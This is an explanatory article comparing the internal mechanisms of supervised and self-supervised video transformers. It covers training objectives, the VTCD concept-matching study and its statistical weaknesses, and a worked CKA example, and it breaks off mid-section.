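# Do self-supervised and supervised video models learn the same internal mechanisms, and how can this be tested?

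## What does it mean for two video models to share a mechanism?

A video model is a neural network that turns a short clip into vectors of numbers, which a further layer can use to name an action, locate an object or predict the next frames. Supervised networks learn from human labels such as "bowling". Self-supervised networks learn without labels. The training program hides part of each clip, and the network learns to predict the hidden part, either as pixels or as internal features. Other networks learn to match clips with text. A *training regime* consists of the objective (the loss that the network minimises), the data and the schedule.

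Networks trained under different regimes can reach similar scores on the same task, but this does not show whether they work the same way internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism" to mean the way a model organises and transforms its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to produce a particular behaviour.

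Two networks may both correctly label a clip in which a ball rolls in from the left, passes behind a screen and comes out on the right. One might keep a running estimate of the ball's position while the screen hides it, and the other might register only that there was a ball earlier and there is one now.

### Inside a video transformer

Most of the models at issue are transformers, networks that process their input as a set of vectors called tokens. Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, adapted the design to video classification. Their network cuts the clip into tubelets, typically blocks 16 pixels square and 2 frames long, and a learned linear map turns each tubelet into one token. A clip of $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels, cut into tubelets of $t \times h \times w$, gives

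$$N = \lfloor T/t \rfloor \cdot \lfloor H/h \rfloor \cdot \lfloor W/w \rfloor$$

tokens, so 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels give 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136. The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention by itself takes no account of order.

A stack of layers updates the tokens; the base version of ViViT has 12. Each layer does two things:

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}^{\ell})) + \mathbf{z}^{\ell}, \qquad \mathbf{z}^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{y}^{\ell})) + \mathbf{y}^{\ell}.$$

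Here $\mathbf{z}^{\ell}$ stands for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, LN is a rescaling step, MSA is multi-head self-attention, and MLP is a small two-layer network.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

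where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and it receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A token at the right edge of the screen can in this way collect information from tokens that showed the ball on the left half a second earlier. The MLP block has no access to other tokens. It applies the same transformation to each one separately, and could, for instance, combine a position and a speed that attention has already delivered there.

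Both equations end by adding the old value back. Barez and colleagues write out the consequence (leaving the rescaling aside): after layer $\ell$, the vector for a token is its starting value plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have written to it so far,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can delete one term, or replace it with the same term from another clip, and see how the output changes. In a classifier, a last linear layer computes the class scores from the final tokens, or from one extra token added for this purpose.

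Architecture limits how closely two models can match. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into flat patches and divides attention into two steps. Each patch first attends to the same position in the other frames, then to the rest of its own frame. For 8 frames of 196 patches, this reduces the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206. But a patch to the right of the screen cannot attend directly to the ball on the left in an earlier frame, as it can in a ViViT with undivided attention. The information must pass between frames and then across the frame. A TimeSformer and a ViViT trained on identical labels could therefore do the same task with attention heads that do not correspond one to one.

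### The training objectives

For labels the standard loss is cross-entropy. If $p_\theta(c \mid V)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $c$ of clip $V$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log p_\theta(c \mid V).$$

Only features that help separate the classes lower this loss, so how much motion a network must represent depends on the label set. Bertasius and colleagues trained a TimeSformer whose attention stayed within each frame. On Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips in 400 classes of human action, it scored 76.9%, against 78.0% for the standard model. On Something-Something-v2, whose 174 classes depend on how things move, it scored 36.6% against 59.5%. A network trained on Kinetics labels can get most of its accuracy from single frames, and may never need to infer where a hidden ball is.

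Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, replaced the labels with missing pixels. Their training program hides 90% of the tubelets, at the same positions in every frame. An encoder processes the visible tenth and a lighter decoder fills in the rest; for later tasks, engineers keep only the encoder. Writing $\Omega$ for the set of hidden tubelets, $V_p$ for the true pixels of tubelet $p$ and $\hat{V}_p$ for the reconstruction, the loss is

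$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} \big\lVert \hat{V}_p - \mathrm{norm}(V_p) \big\rVert^2,$$

with normalised pixels as targets, the form that *MGMAE* (2023), a later variant, gives for VideoMAE. Hiding the same positions throughout matters because a network could otherwise copy a still patch from a neighbouring frame. When Tong and colleagues hid whole frames instead, accuracy on Something-Something-v2 after fine-tuning fell from 69.6% to 61.5%.

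A mask of this kind hides part of the picture much as a screen would, except that the target pixels behind the mask include the ball. When a real screen hides the ball, the target pixels show the screen, so tracking the ball lowers the loss only indirectly, by helping the model predict the pixels where the ball reappears.

Latent prediction changes the target from pixels to features. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trained V-JEPA with the loss

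$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \big\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}_\theta(y)) \big\rVert_1 .$$

The encoder $E_\theta$ processes the visible part $x$. The predictor $P_\phi$ takes the encoder's output and the positions $\Delta_y$ of the hidden part $y$, and predicts the features there. The targets come from $\bar{E}_\theta$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) gives the update rule for its weights as $\bar{\theta}_{t+1} = \alpha\bar{\theta}_t + (1-\alpha)\theta_t$. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents training from adjusting the targets to match the predictions. Without the slow copy and the stop-gradient, the encoder could output the same vector for every clip and bring the loss to zero.

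It is less certain why the precautions work. Bardes and colleagues point out that the best possible predictor under an absolute-error loss outputs the median of the target given the visible part of the clip. With such a predictor, the encoder can lower the loss further only by capturing more information about the clip. They hypothesize that the slow copy keeps the predictor near this optimum.

The slow copy processes the entire clip before the program picks out the vectors for the hidden positions. Unlike a pixel target, the target for a patch of screen can therefore carry information about the ball behind it, if the encoder has learned to include it. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) keeps the same objective but uses larger models and over a million hours of video.

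Video-text contrast borrows its method from CLIP, an image model which, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, note, aligns visual and language representations by contrastive learning. In a batch of $B$ clips with their texts, let $v_i$ be the vector for clip $i$, $u_i$ the vector for its text and $\tau$ a scaling constant. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(v_i^{\top}u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(v_i^{\top}u_j/\tau)},$$

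plus a mirrored term that picks the right clip for each text. What the captions leave out matters only if it happens to help tell clips apart. A caption like "a child plays with a ball" does little to make a network follow the ball behind the screen. InternVideo and VideoPrism, the best-known video models of this kind, both combine contrast with a masked objective, so neither is a clean specimen of it.

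Published video models differ in training data and schedule as well as in objective, so comparing them doesn't show that the objective caused a given difference. For this reason, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, treat their results as associations with model families. They probed V-JEPA, VideoMAE and a video generator, but no supervised model.

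Bardes and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison. They trained two networks of the same size on the same 2 million videos with the same masking scheme, one to predict pixels and one to predict features. They then froze both networks and trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of each. The feature-predicting network scored 73.7% on Kinetics-400, against 68.6% for the pixel-predicting one. On Something-Something-v2 the scores were 66.2% and 66.0%, a gap too small to interpret from one pair of models. The choice of target seems to change what a probe can extract about appearance more than about motion, at least at this scale. These results show what information can be decoded from networks trained with two self-supervised objectives, but not whether the networks share internal computations.

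### Supervised from scratch, or fine-tuned

A network is *supervised from scratch* if its training on labels started from random weights, and *fine-tuned* if it started from weights learned with another objective. The literature uses these terms loosely, which matters here because a fine-tuned network inherits its weights, and quite possibly its features, from the earlier stage.

Strong video transformers of the from-scratch kind are rare, for a practical reason. Bertasius and colleagues got TimeSformer to only 64.8% on Kinetics-400 from random weights, even with longer training and more data augmentation; starting from an image classifier, it reached 75.8% to 78.0%, depending on the image set. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern with a different network, and more sharply on motion:

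| Starting weights | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (supervised from scratch) | 32.6% | 68.8% |
| Image classifier (labels on ImageNet-21K) | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| VideoMAE (then fine-tuned) | 69.6% | 80.0% |

ViViT, which Joseph and colleagues list as the supervised counterpart to V-JEPA, belongs in the middle row. It was trained with labels throughout, but first on still images. Arnab and colleagues initialized even its first layer from the image model. Their best-performing method copies the image model's filter into the central frame of each tubelet and sets the weights for the other frames to zero, so the network starts by using one frame per tubelet and has to learn to use the rest.

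Suppose a researcher finds the same hidden-ball feature in VideoMAE and in a VideoMAE fine-tuned on Kinetics labels. The match may only mean that fine-tuning did not change the feature. Evidence that labels lead to the feature independently would have to come from a network that never had masked pretraining. The same caution applies to the 2024 concept-matching study that supplies most of the direct evidence comparing supervised and self-supervised models.

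Fine-tuning can also make different models perform alike. When Bardes and colleagues fine-tuned their matched pair on Kinetics-400, the pixel-trained network reached 85.4% accuracy and the feature-trained one 85.6%, although the two had differed by five points when frozen. Accuracy alone cannot show whether their internal mechanisms converged or whether they reached similar scores through different mechanisms.

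### Four levels of sameness

The weakest claim is that the same information is *decodable* from both models. For example, a researcher trains a probe on each network's activations to output the ball's position while the screen hides it, and both probes succeed. But, as Punzo and colleagues stress, a probe measures what can be recovered from the activations, which the network may not use. A powerful probe might even compute the position itself by finding the ball's speed in the early tokens and extrapolating.

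A stronger claim is that the models share a *geometry*, meaning that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. Suppose we run both networks on a thousand clips of balls that vary in colour, speed and position. In one network, clips with the ball at the same hidden position might cluster. In the other, clips might cluster by colour, with position accounting for little of the variation. A probe could still decode position from both networks, even though their geometries differ. The usual measure of shared geometry is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other.

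Two networks can have similar geometry but different *features*. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that responds to one recognisable property, such as "an object is present but out of sight". That property may account for only a small part of the variation between clips. If two networks represent colours, backgrounds and screens in a similar arrangement, their CKA score will be high whether or not both have the hidden-object feature. Researchers have to search for that feature specifically to find it in both networks.

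The strongest claim is that corresponding components play the same *causal role*, meaning that they compute the same function. Both networks might have the hidden-object feature, but only one might use it. In that network, a middle-layer attention head carries the ball's speed to the screen tokens, an MLP block updates the position, and later layers use the result to predict where the ball will emerge. In the other, the feature is a by-product that nothing downstream depends on, and the network handles the ball's reappearance by attending directly to the earlier frames. Barez and colleagues would not call this by-product a feature, because their definition requires causal relevance, but keeping the levels separate makes the disagreement easier to see.

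Two interventions test whether a component has a causal role in a model's behavior. Ablation removes or suppresses the component to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. For example, the activation could come from a clip where a ball stops behind a screen and be copied into the run on a clip where the ball rolls on.

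The order of the levels reflects how strong each claim is, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, two networks could carry out the same algorithm on differently arranged representations, which is roughly what Barez and colleagues mean by weak as opposed to strong universality.

Results at these levels can differ widely, even within one network. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) fed a ViViT trained on Kinetics-400 two bowling clips, one ending in a strike and one in the gutter. The model labelled both "bowling" with almost equal confidence. A linear probe told the two apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer, which Chereddy rightly dismissed as a response to superficial differences. The distance between the two sets of activations, however, grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer.

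Chereddy then zeroed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the "bowling" score. In the strike clip, the score fell only from 17.0 to 16.7, so the label hardly depended on those tokens. Chereddy also patched single components from the strike run into the gutter run. Patching attention restored part of the final difference, and patching MLP blocks restored more. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence, which the MLP blocks then compose into an outcome.

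The roles may be real, but the evidence is one pair of clips. Any difference between the clips, such as lighting or camera angle, counts towards the supposed success signal. Residual-stream vectors also tend to grow longer with depth, which alone would widen the distance between the two clips' vectors. The case does show that quite different internal states can produce the same label.

### Where the universality claim comes from

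Researchers first asked whether separately trained networks converge on the same internals by comparing networks trained from different random seeds. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several copies of one image classifier from different random weights and looked for units that responded alike across copies. Some features appeared reliably in several copies and others did not. Groups of units often spanned the same subspace even when the individual units had no one-to-one match.

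Olah and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis in their essay *Zoom In* (2020), which launched the research programme on circuits, the small subnetworks through which features combine. Their hypothesis, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called it speculative and supported it with a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in image classifiers of several architectures.

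All of those networks learned from labels. The early experiments varied the seed, the architecture and, to some extent, the images, but not the kind of objective. Barez and colleagues now state the hypothesis for models trained independently on "similar tasks", and it is not obvious that naming an action and filling in missing pixels are similar in the way the hypothesis requires. Comparing supervised and self-supervised video models is therefore a harder test of the hypothesis than the early experiments were.

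The answer affects how much work it takes to understand each new video model. Joseph and colleagues describe mechanistic work on video as still limited by computing costs and a lack of tools, so few models will ever be analysed in detail. If universality holds at the level of causal role, a researcher who has traced how V-JEPA follows a ball behind a screen knows what to look for in ViViT, and a fault found in one model is a reason to check the other. If the two models agree only in what a probe can decode, the explanation applies only to V-JEPA, and the researcher has to analyse ViViT from scratch.

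## Which concepts recur in supervised and self-supervised video models?

The most direct way to test whether supervised and self-supervised models learn the same features is to look for features in both and compare them. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) did this with four video transformers in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. Two of the models were trained with labels, one with masked reconstruction and one with videos paired with text. The researchers looked for concepts, which are clusters of activations that mark similar regions across videos, such as the moving object in each clip or the top-left corner of the frame. They found some concepts in all four models and concluded that certain mechanisms are universal in video transformers.

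That conclusion goes further than the evidence, for reasons that lie in the details of the method and in the choice of models.

### How the method finds a concept

Kowal and colleagues ran Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD) separately on each attention head in every layer. They mainly used the keys, the vectors that determine which tokens receive attention, because earlier work found that they form the most meaningful clusters.

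The first step cuts each clip into tubelets, which here means connected regions of space and time, not the fixed blocks that the network takes as input. SLIC, a variant of k-means clustering, forms these regions by grouping tokens that have similar keys and lie close together in the clip. A compactness setting controls how much closeness counts relative to similarity. Lowering it lets a region follow the outline of an object such as a rolling ball, while raising it makes the regions more like regular blocks. Kowal and colleagues asked for 12 regions per clip and tuned the compactness separately for each model, from 0.01 to 0.15.

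Averaging the keys within a region gives one vector per tubelet. With 30 clips, the number in the study, a head yields roughly 360 of these vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $T$. The second step groups tubelets from different clips into concepts. Earlier methods for image models used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates $T$ by a product $WC$. The matrix $W$ records how strongly each tubelet belongs to each concept, and each row of $C$ is the centre of one concept. This requires that no entry be negative, and transformer activations often are. VTCD therefore uses the convex variant, which replaces $W$ with $TG$ and solves

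$$\min_{G,\,C\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert T - TGC \rVert^2 ,$$

where $G$ holds weights that sum to one, so each column of $TG$ is a weighted average of columns of $T$ and can take either sign.

Suppose one clip shows a ball rolling across a table and another shows a moving toy car. If a head produces similar keys for moving objects, the algorithm groups the tubelets around the ball and the car into the same concept. A researcher then watches the marked regions and names the concept, for example "object tracking". The name is the researcher's interpretation, and the algorithm doesn't use it.

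### Which concepts a model depends on

A coherent cluster can have no effect on the model's output. Researchers usually check for an effect by setting one concept's tokens to zero and measuring how much performance drops. In transformers, this hardly changes performance because attention layers are robust to small disturbances. If two heads both encode a ball's position, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter.

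Kowal and colleagues instead mask a large share of all concepts at once, chosen at random across layers and heads, and repeat this thousands of times. They call the procedure Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS). The importance of concept $c_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(D(\tilde{y}, y) - D(\hat{y}_k, y)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \in C^k],$$

where $C^k$ is the set of concepts masked in round $k$, $D$ measures performance against the correct answer $y$, $\tilde{y}$ is the normal output and $\hat{y}_k$ the output under masking. In many rounds both of the heads that carry the ball's position lose it together, so the drop shows up in both their scores. They used 4,000 rounds for most models and 8,000 for one that was slower to converge.

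Kowal and colleagues tested their ranking by removing concepts in order of importance. With a good ranking, performance should fall quickly when the most important concepts are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. On a video classifier, their summary measure for removing the most important first (lower is better) was 0.094, compared with 0.240 for random crops of the video ranked by masking them one at a time. For the reverse order (higher is better), it was 0.625, compared with 0.300. Most of this second improvement came from the scoring method, CRIS, since random crops ranked by CRIS reached 0.607.

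Kowal and colleagues also used the ranking to improve the classifier's accuracy on six action classes that involve spilling. When they deleted the least important third of its heads, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.4%.

These are proper ablations, and they tie the concepts to behaviour more firmly than clustering alone could. However, zeroing a large share of a network's concepts puts it in a state that did not occur in training, so the scores may partly reflect how the network breaks down. More importantly for the present question, Kowal and colleagues ran these validation tests only on the two models trained with labels. They added the other two models afterwards, to check which concepts recur.

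### Scoring a match

A Rosetta concept is a concept whose marked regions overlap strongly across several models. The idea extends earlier work that matched single neurons between image models. For $D$ models, let $B^j$ be the set of tokens that a concept in model $j$ marks over the same clips. The score is intersection over union,

$$R = \frac{|B^1 \cap \dots \cap B^D|}{|B^1 \cup \dots \cup B^D|}.$$

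Take a tiny clip of two frames with 16 tokens each, in which a ball rolls to the right. Four models each have a concept that roughly follows the ball:

| Model added | Tokens it marks | Marked by all so far | Marked by any so far | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| B | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |

The four-way score is 2/12, or 0.17, although models A and B overlap on half of their combined area. Adding a model can never raise the score, because the intersection cannot grow and the union cannot shrink. Any two models in a four-way match therefore overlap by at least the four-way score.

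Comparing every combination of concepts would take too long, so Kowal and colleagues kept only the most important 15% of concepts in each model. They then built up from pairs to triples to quadruples and dropped any combination that scored below 0.15.

Kowal and colleagues calculated CRIS scores using each model's own training loss. The self-supervised model has no classifier, so its loss measures how well it fills in missing pixels. A concept can therefore pass the importance filter in one model because it helps to identify an action, and in another because it helps to reconstruct part of the image.

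### The four models and what they shared

The first model, TCOW, follows an object that goes behind or inside something else. *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a modified version of TimeSformer, the network with divided attention. Given a clip and a mask of the target in the first frame, TCOW outputs masks for the target, whatever is hiding it and whatever contains it. It was trained on scenes from Kubric, a simulator that supplies an object's true position even when the object is hidden from view.

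The second and third are both VideoMAE models trained on Something-Something-v2, one to classify actions and the other to reconstruct masked pixels. The fourth is InternVideo, which Kowal and colleagues describe as trained contrastively on 12 million clips and 100 million image-text pairs.

A search for Rosetta concepts in two classes of Something-Something-v2 that depend on motion, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something", returned 40 four-way matches. Their average score was 17.1, where 100 is perfect overlap, compared with 0.6 for all possible four-way combinations.

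Kowal and colleagues inspected the matches by eye and report that the concepts change with depth. In early layers the concepts divide the clip by position in space and time. In middle layers they follow individual objects, and in every model except TCOW some follow hands. In deeper layers they represent events. Three models have a concept for a container before something drops into it, and two have one for an object in the hand until the hand lets go.

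The layer numbers are less orderly than this description. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), on the project page *VTCD*, give them for four of the four-way matches:

| Shared concept | TCOW | Supervised VideoMAE | Self-supervised VideoMAE | InternVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial position | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Spatial position | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Object tracking | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Object tracking | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

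In the last row, a concept from layer 4 of TCOW matches one from layer 10 of the self-supervised VideoMAE. The matching rule ignores depth, so it can pair an early layer of one network with a late layer of another. These four examples, which the researchers picked for display, cannot show whether training on labels moves object tracking to earlier layers.

Models trained on labels also differ in which layers contain the most important concepts. In the supplement to *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024), Kowal and colleagues plot average concept importance by layer for TCOW and the supervised VideoMAE. TCOW depends most on layer 3 and least on its last layer, whereas VideoMAE depends most on layers 6 and 12. They attribute this difference to the models' tasks, since tracking requires positions and objects, while naming a fine-grained action requires event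 concepts that form in late layers. They plot no such curve for the self-supervised model.

Both exceptions to the general pattern have explanations that don't involve the training objective. TCOW has no concept for hands, and it was trained on simulated scenes of objects falling and colliding. InternVideo lacks the event concepts, which Kowal and colleagues attribute to training mostly on still images, with limited modelling of time. In *InternVideo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built the video-text part of their system on the image model CLIP and initialized the added parameters so that the network's output at first matched CLIP's exactly. A network with that history might lack event concepts whatever its objective.

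The self-supervised VideoMAE was not trained to relate objects to containers, yet one of its event concepts picks out the container in advance. With InternVideo excluded, the three models that share this concept appear to be TCOW and the two VideoMAEs. The concept is expected in TCOW because its labels include container masks. Masked reconstruction seems to have led to a similar region without those labels.

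Kowal and colleagues checked the object concepts against human annotations in DAVIS'16, a benchmark for following one object through a video. On the training videos, they recorded which attention heads contained the concepts that best fitted the true masks. On new videos, they searched only those heads and chose the concept that best fitted the true mask in the first frame. The average overlap with the true masks was 45.0 for the self-supervised VideoMAE, 43.1 for the supervised VideoMAE and 45.8 for InternVideo. These scores rose to 68.1, 66.6 and 68.0 when they used SAM, a separate segmentation model, to sharpen the outlines. They left out TCOW, which had been trained on segmentation.

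All three models therefore contain regions that follow a visible object about equally well, and this did not require action labels. The test uses ground-truth masks to choose the heads and then the concept, so it is closer to a probe than to evidence of how each network uses the object. A two-point difference between single models is too small to interpret.

The evidence is weaker for hidden objects. The best concepts VTCD found in TCOW located containers almost as well as the model's own output did, with an overlap of 73.8 against 78.2. For the target, which often disappears from view, they reached only about half the model's overlap (19.2 against 36.8), although TCOW was trained specifically to track hidden objects. Kowal and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the two VideoMAEs.

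### Why 17.1 against 0.6 is not a significance test

Kowal and colleagues present the gap between 17.1 and 0.6 as an indication that the matches are significant. But they kept only combinations that scored above 15, so the average had to exceed 15. The selected matches average 2.1 points above the threshold, which suggests that most of them lie close to it.

The figure of 0.6 is about what unrelated masks would give. If four masks each cover a random quarter of the tokens, the expected score is close to

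$$\frac{0.25^4}{1 - 0.75^4} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 on the percentage scale. Most combinations pair things like a corner of the frame in one model with a ball in another, so a low average is unsurprising and does not tell us how often a score of 15 arises by accident.

A score of 15 does not rule out accidental overlap. Masks scattered at random would each have to cover about 62% of the clip to reach that score, but the SLIC method used in this study favours compact, connected regions, about 12 per clip, in every model. Two such regions near the middle of the frame can overlap heavily without any common cause in the networks. For example, one of VideoMAE's most important concepts marks the centre of the video. In a clip where the ball rolls through the centre, that position concept would overlap with another model's object concept.

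The number of possible combinations also matters. Suppose each model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with five concepts per head. The importance filter would leave 108 concepts per model, and therefore about 136 million four-way combinations. Forty matches are a tiny share of these, but we can't tell whether 40 is many or few without knowing how high scores run when concepts don't correspond. The matches may also not be separate findings. Eleven concepts, two or three from each model, can form more than 40 quadruples if they mark nearly the same region. Kowal and colleagues do not report how many distinct concepts the matches involve.

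There is no null baseline that keeps the shape and placement of the regions but breaks the correspondence, for example by using an untrained network. Such baselines can be simple. *TraCE* (2026), a later method for explaining video models, groups concepts into trajectories, objects and scenes. It counts how many of the 50 most important feature dimensions two groups share and reports this count alongside the number expected by chance, 3.26.

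This criticism applies most strongly to the position concepts. All of these networks process tokens that carry some positional information, and an algorithm that rewards compactness will tend to return blocks of neighbouring tokens. An untrained transformer might well show the same "spatiotemporal basis" in its early layers. Object and container concepts are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because their regions have to move with something in the clip.

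### The two VideoMAEs probably share their weights

The best comparison for this question is between VideoMAE trained with labels and VideoMAE trained without them, because the two models share an architecture and a dataset but have different objectives. Kowal and colleagues call the first model "supervised" and say that they used public checkpoints, but they do not say how that model's training began. All the available evidence suggests that it began with masked reconstruction.

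The poster *VTCD*, by Kowal, Dave and colleagues, labels the same model "FT VideoMAE", where "FT" is the usual abbreviation for fine-tuned. *VideoMAE Model Zoo*, which covers the released weights, lists each Something-Something-v2 classifier beside the self-supervised checkpoint for the same configuration and includes no classifier trained from scratch. According to Hugging Face's model card for one of these classifiers, *VideoMAE (base-sized model, fine-tuned on Something-Something-v2)*, the model had 2,400 epochs of self-supervised training followed by supervised fine-tuning. There was also little reason to release a from-scratch version, since the one that Tong and colleagues trained was less than half as accurate as the fine-tuned model.

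The list includes two base-sized versions, pretrained with masked reconstruction for 800 and 2,400 epochs, so the supervised model could have been fine-tuned from the self-supervised model in the study or from a version pretrained for a different number of epochs. If it was fine-tuned from the model in the study, a concept that appears in both may have been learned during pretraining and kept through fine-tuning. For example, the container concept in the supervised VideoMAE may have formed without labels.

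Neither the paper nor the project page reports a match score for these two models alone. A high score would be hard to interpret, but a low one would show that fine-tuning on labels had reorganised the features.

TCOW provides the better evidence because it has a different pattern of attention, learned from synthetic scenes, and has no apparent connection to VideoMAE's weights. Any two models in a four-way match overlap by at least the four-way score, so in each of the 40 matches, a concept in TCOW overlaps by at least 15% with one in the self-supervised VideoMAE. Differences in data and architecture usually weaken a comparison between models, but here they make the agreement more impressive.

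To run TCOW on Something-Something-v2, Kowal and colleagues marked the most salient object in the first frame by hand, because the model needs a target. TCOW's tracking concepts on these clips therefore depend on a human's choice of object. A match with the self-supervised VideoMAE shows that a model trained by masked reconstruction has regions that follow the object a person would pick out. It is weaker evidence that the two networks learned the same way of finding objects, because TCOW was given its target.

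TCOW was also trained on object masks, not action labels. The study therefore includes no model trained from scratch to classify actions, so it does not show whether action labels alone would produce any of these concepts.

### The same region for different reasons

Even a perfect overlap would only show that two models respond in the same places. In a clip of a ball rolling across a patterned rug, TCOW might mark the ball because the mask in the first frame identified it as the target. The self-supervised VideoMAE might mark it because those patches move together while the rug stays still. InternVideo might mark it because captions contain the word "ball". The three regions would coincide even though different computations produced them. If the ball stopped, only the concept based on motion should disappear.

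The score can also be high for two concepts that visibly differ in content. Kowal and colleagues found that the second most important concept in the supervised VideoMAE marks a container but not the object falling into it, which leaves a ring-like shape. If the ring covers ten tokens and the object fills two more in the middle, a concept in another model that marks both the container and the object would overlap with the ring by 10/12, or 83%, far above the threshold. Yet only the second concept includes the object, which is the important difference when identifying what is inside the container.

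Comparing keys can also miss differences between the models, because two heads could have keys that single out the ball but pass on different information through their values, such as its colour in one model and its speed in the other.

VTCD is also unlikely to find concepts that are not confined to one place, whichever model it is applied to. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that compact regions make such concepts difficult to capture. Camera movement and lighting changes, for example, affect the whole frame. If supervised and self-supervised models differed mainly in how they represent such properties, a search for Rosetta concepts would miss that difference and return only the localised features the models share.

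### Later work on video concepts

Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, are not restricted to compact regions. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to two self-supervised models, VideoMAE, which is trained on video, and DINOv2, which is trained on images. The dictionaries contained interpretable features for objects, scene elements and actions. But standard sparse autoencoders did not keep the same feature active as an object moved from frame to frame, so a researcher could not follow a concept through the clip. SLIC has an advantage here because it builds continuity over time into the tubelets. The study compared only these two self-supervised models, and it scored the interpretability of features within each model's own feature space.

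*Concepts in Motion* (2025) instead defines concepts in words. A vision-language model proposes names for objects and actions in the training videos, a filter removes near-duplicates, and a classifier makes predictions from how strongly each clip matches the remaining names. This makes individual predictions easier to explain. The method would be unsuitable for testing universality, however, because two models described with the same list of words will appear to share concepts whether or not they formed them on their own.

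## How similar are whole layers, and can one model's layers replace another's?

Researchers can compare everything in two layers at once, including properties that fill the whole frame, instead of searching for matching concepts. They run the same $n$ clips through both networks and reduce each clip's tokens to one vector, often by averaging them. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $X$ for a layer of one network and a matrix $Y$ for a layer of the other, with one row per clip and one column per unit. A similarity measure then computes a single score from the two matrices.

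These scores describe geometry. The main studies that apply them to video compare video models with language models or human brains, so they give only indirect evidence about whether supervised and self-supervised video models resemble each other.

### Four measures on four clips

Take four clips in which a ball has just rolled behind a screen. The ball is red or blue, and it is behind the left or the right half of the screen. Suppose two networks each have two units, the first for the ball's position and the second for its colour:

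$$X = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & -1 \\ -3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ -1 & 3 \\ 1 & -3 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are red-left, blue-left, red-right and blue-right. Both networks represent colour and position. In $X$ the position unit varies three times as much as the colour unit, and in $Y$ it is the other way round.

After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA is

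$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The columns here already average zero, and the three products are

$$X^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 12 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

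The score is therefore

$$\frac{12^2 + 12^2}{\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+36^2}} = \frac{288}{1312} \approx 0.22.$$

This CKA value is low, although a probe could read position and colour perfectly from either network. CKA stays the same if we rotate the activations or multiply them all by one number, so it doesn't matter which unit carries which property. But CKA does change if we stretch a single direction, and $X$ and $Y$ differ only by stretching.

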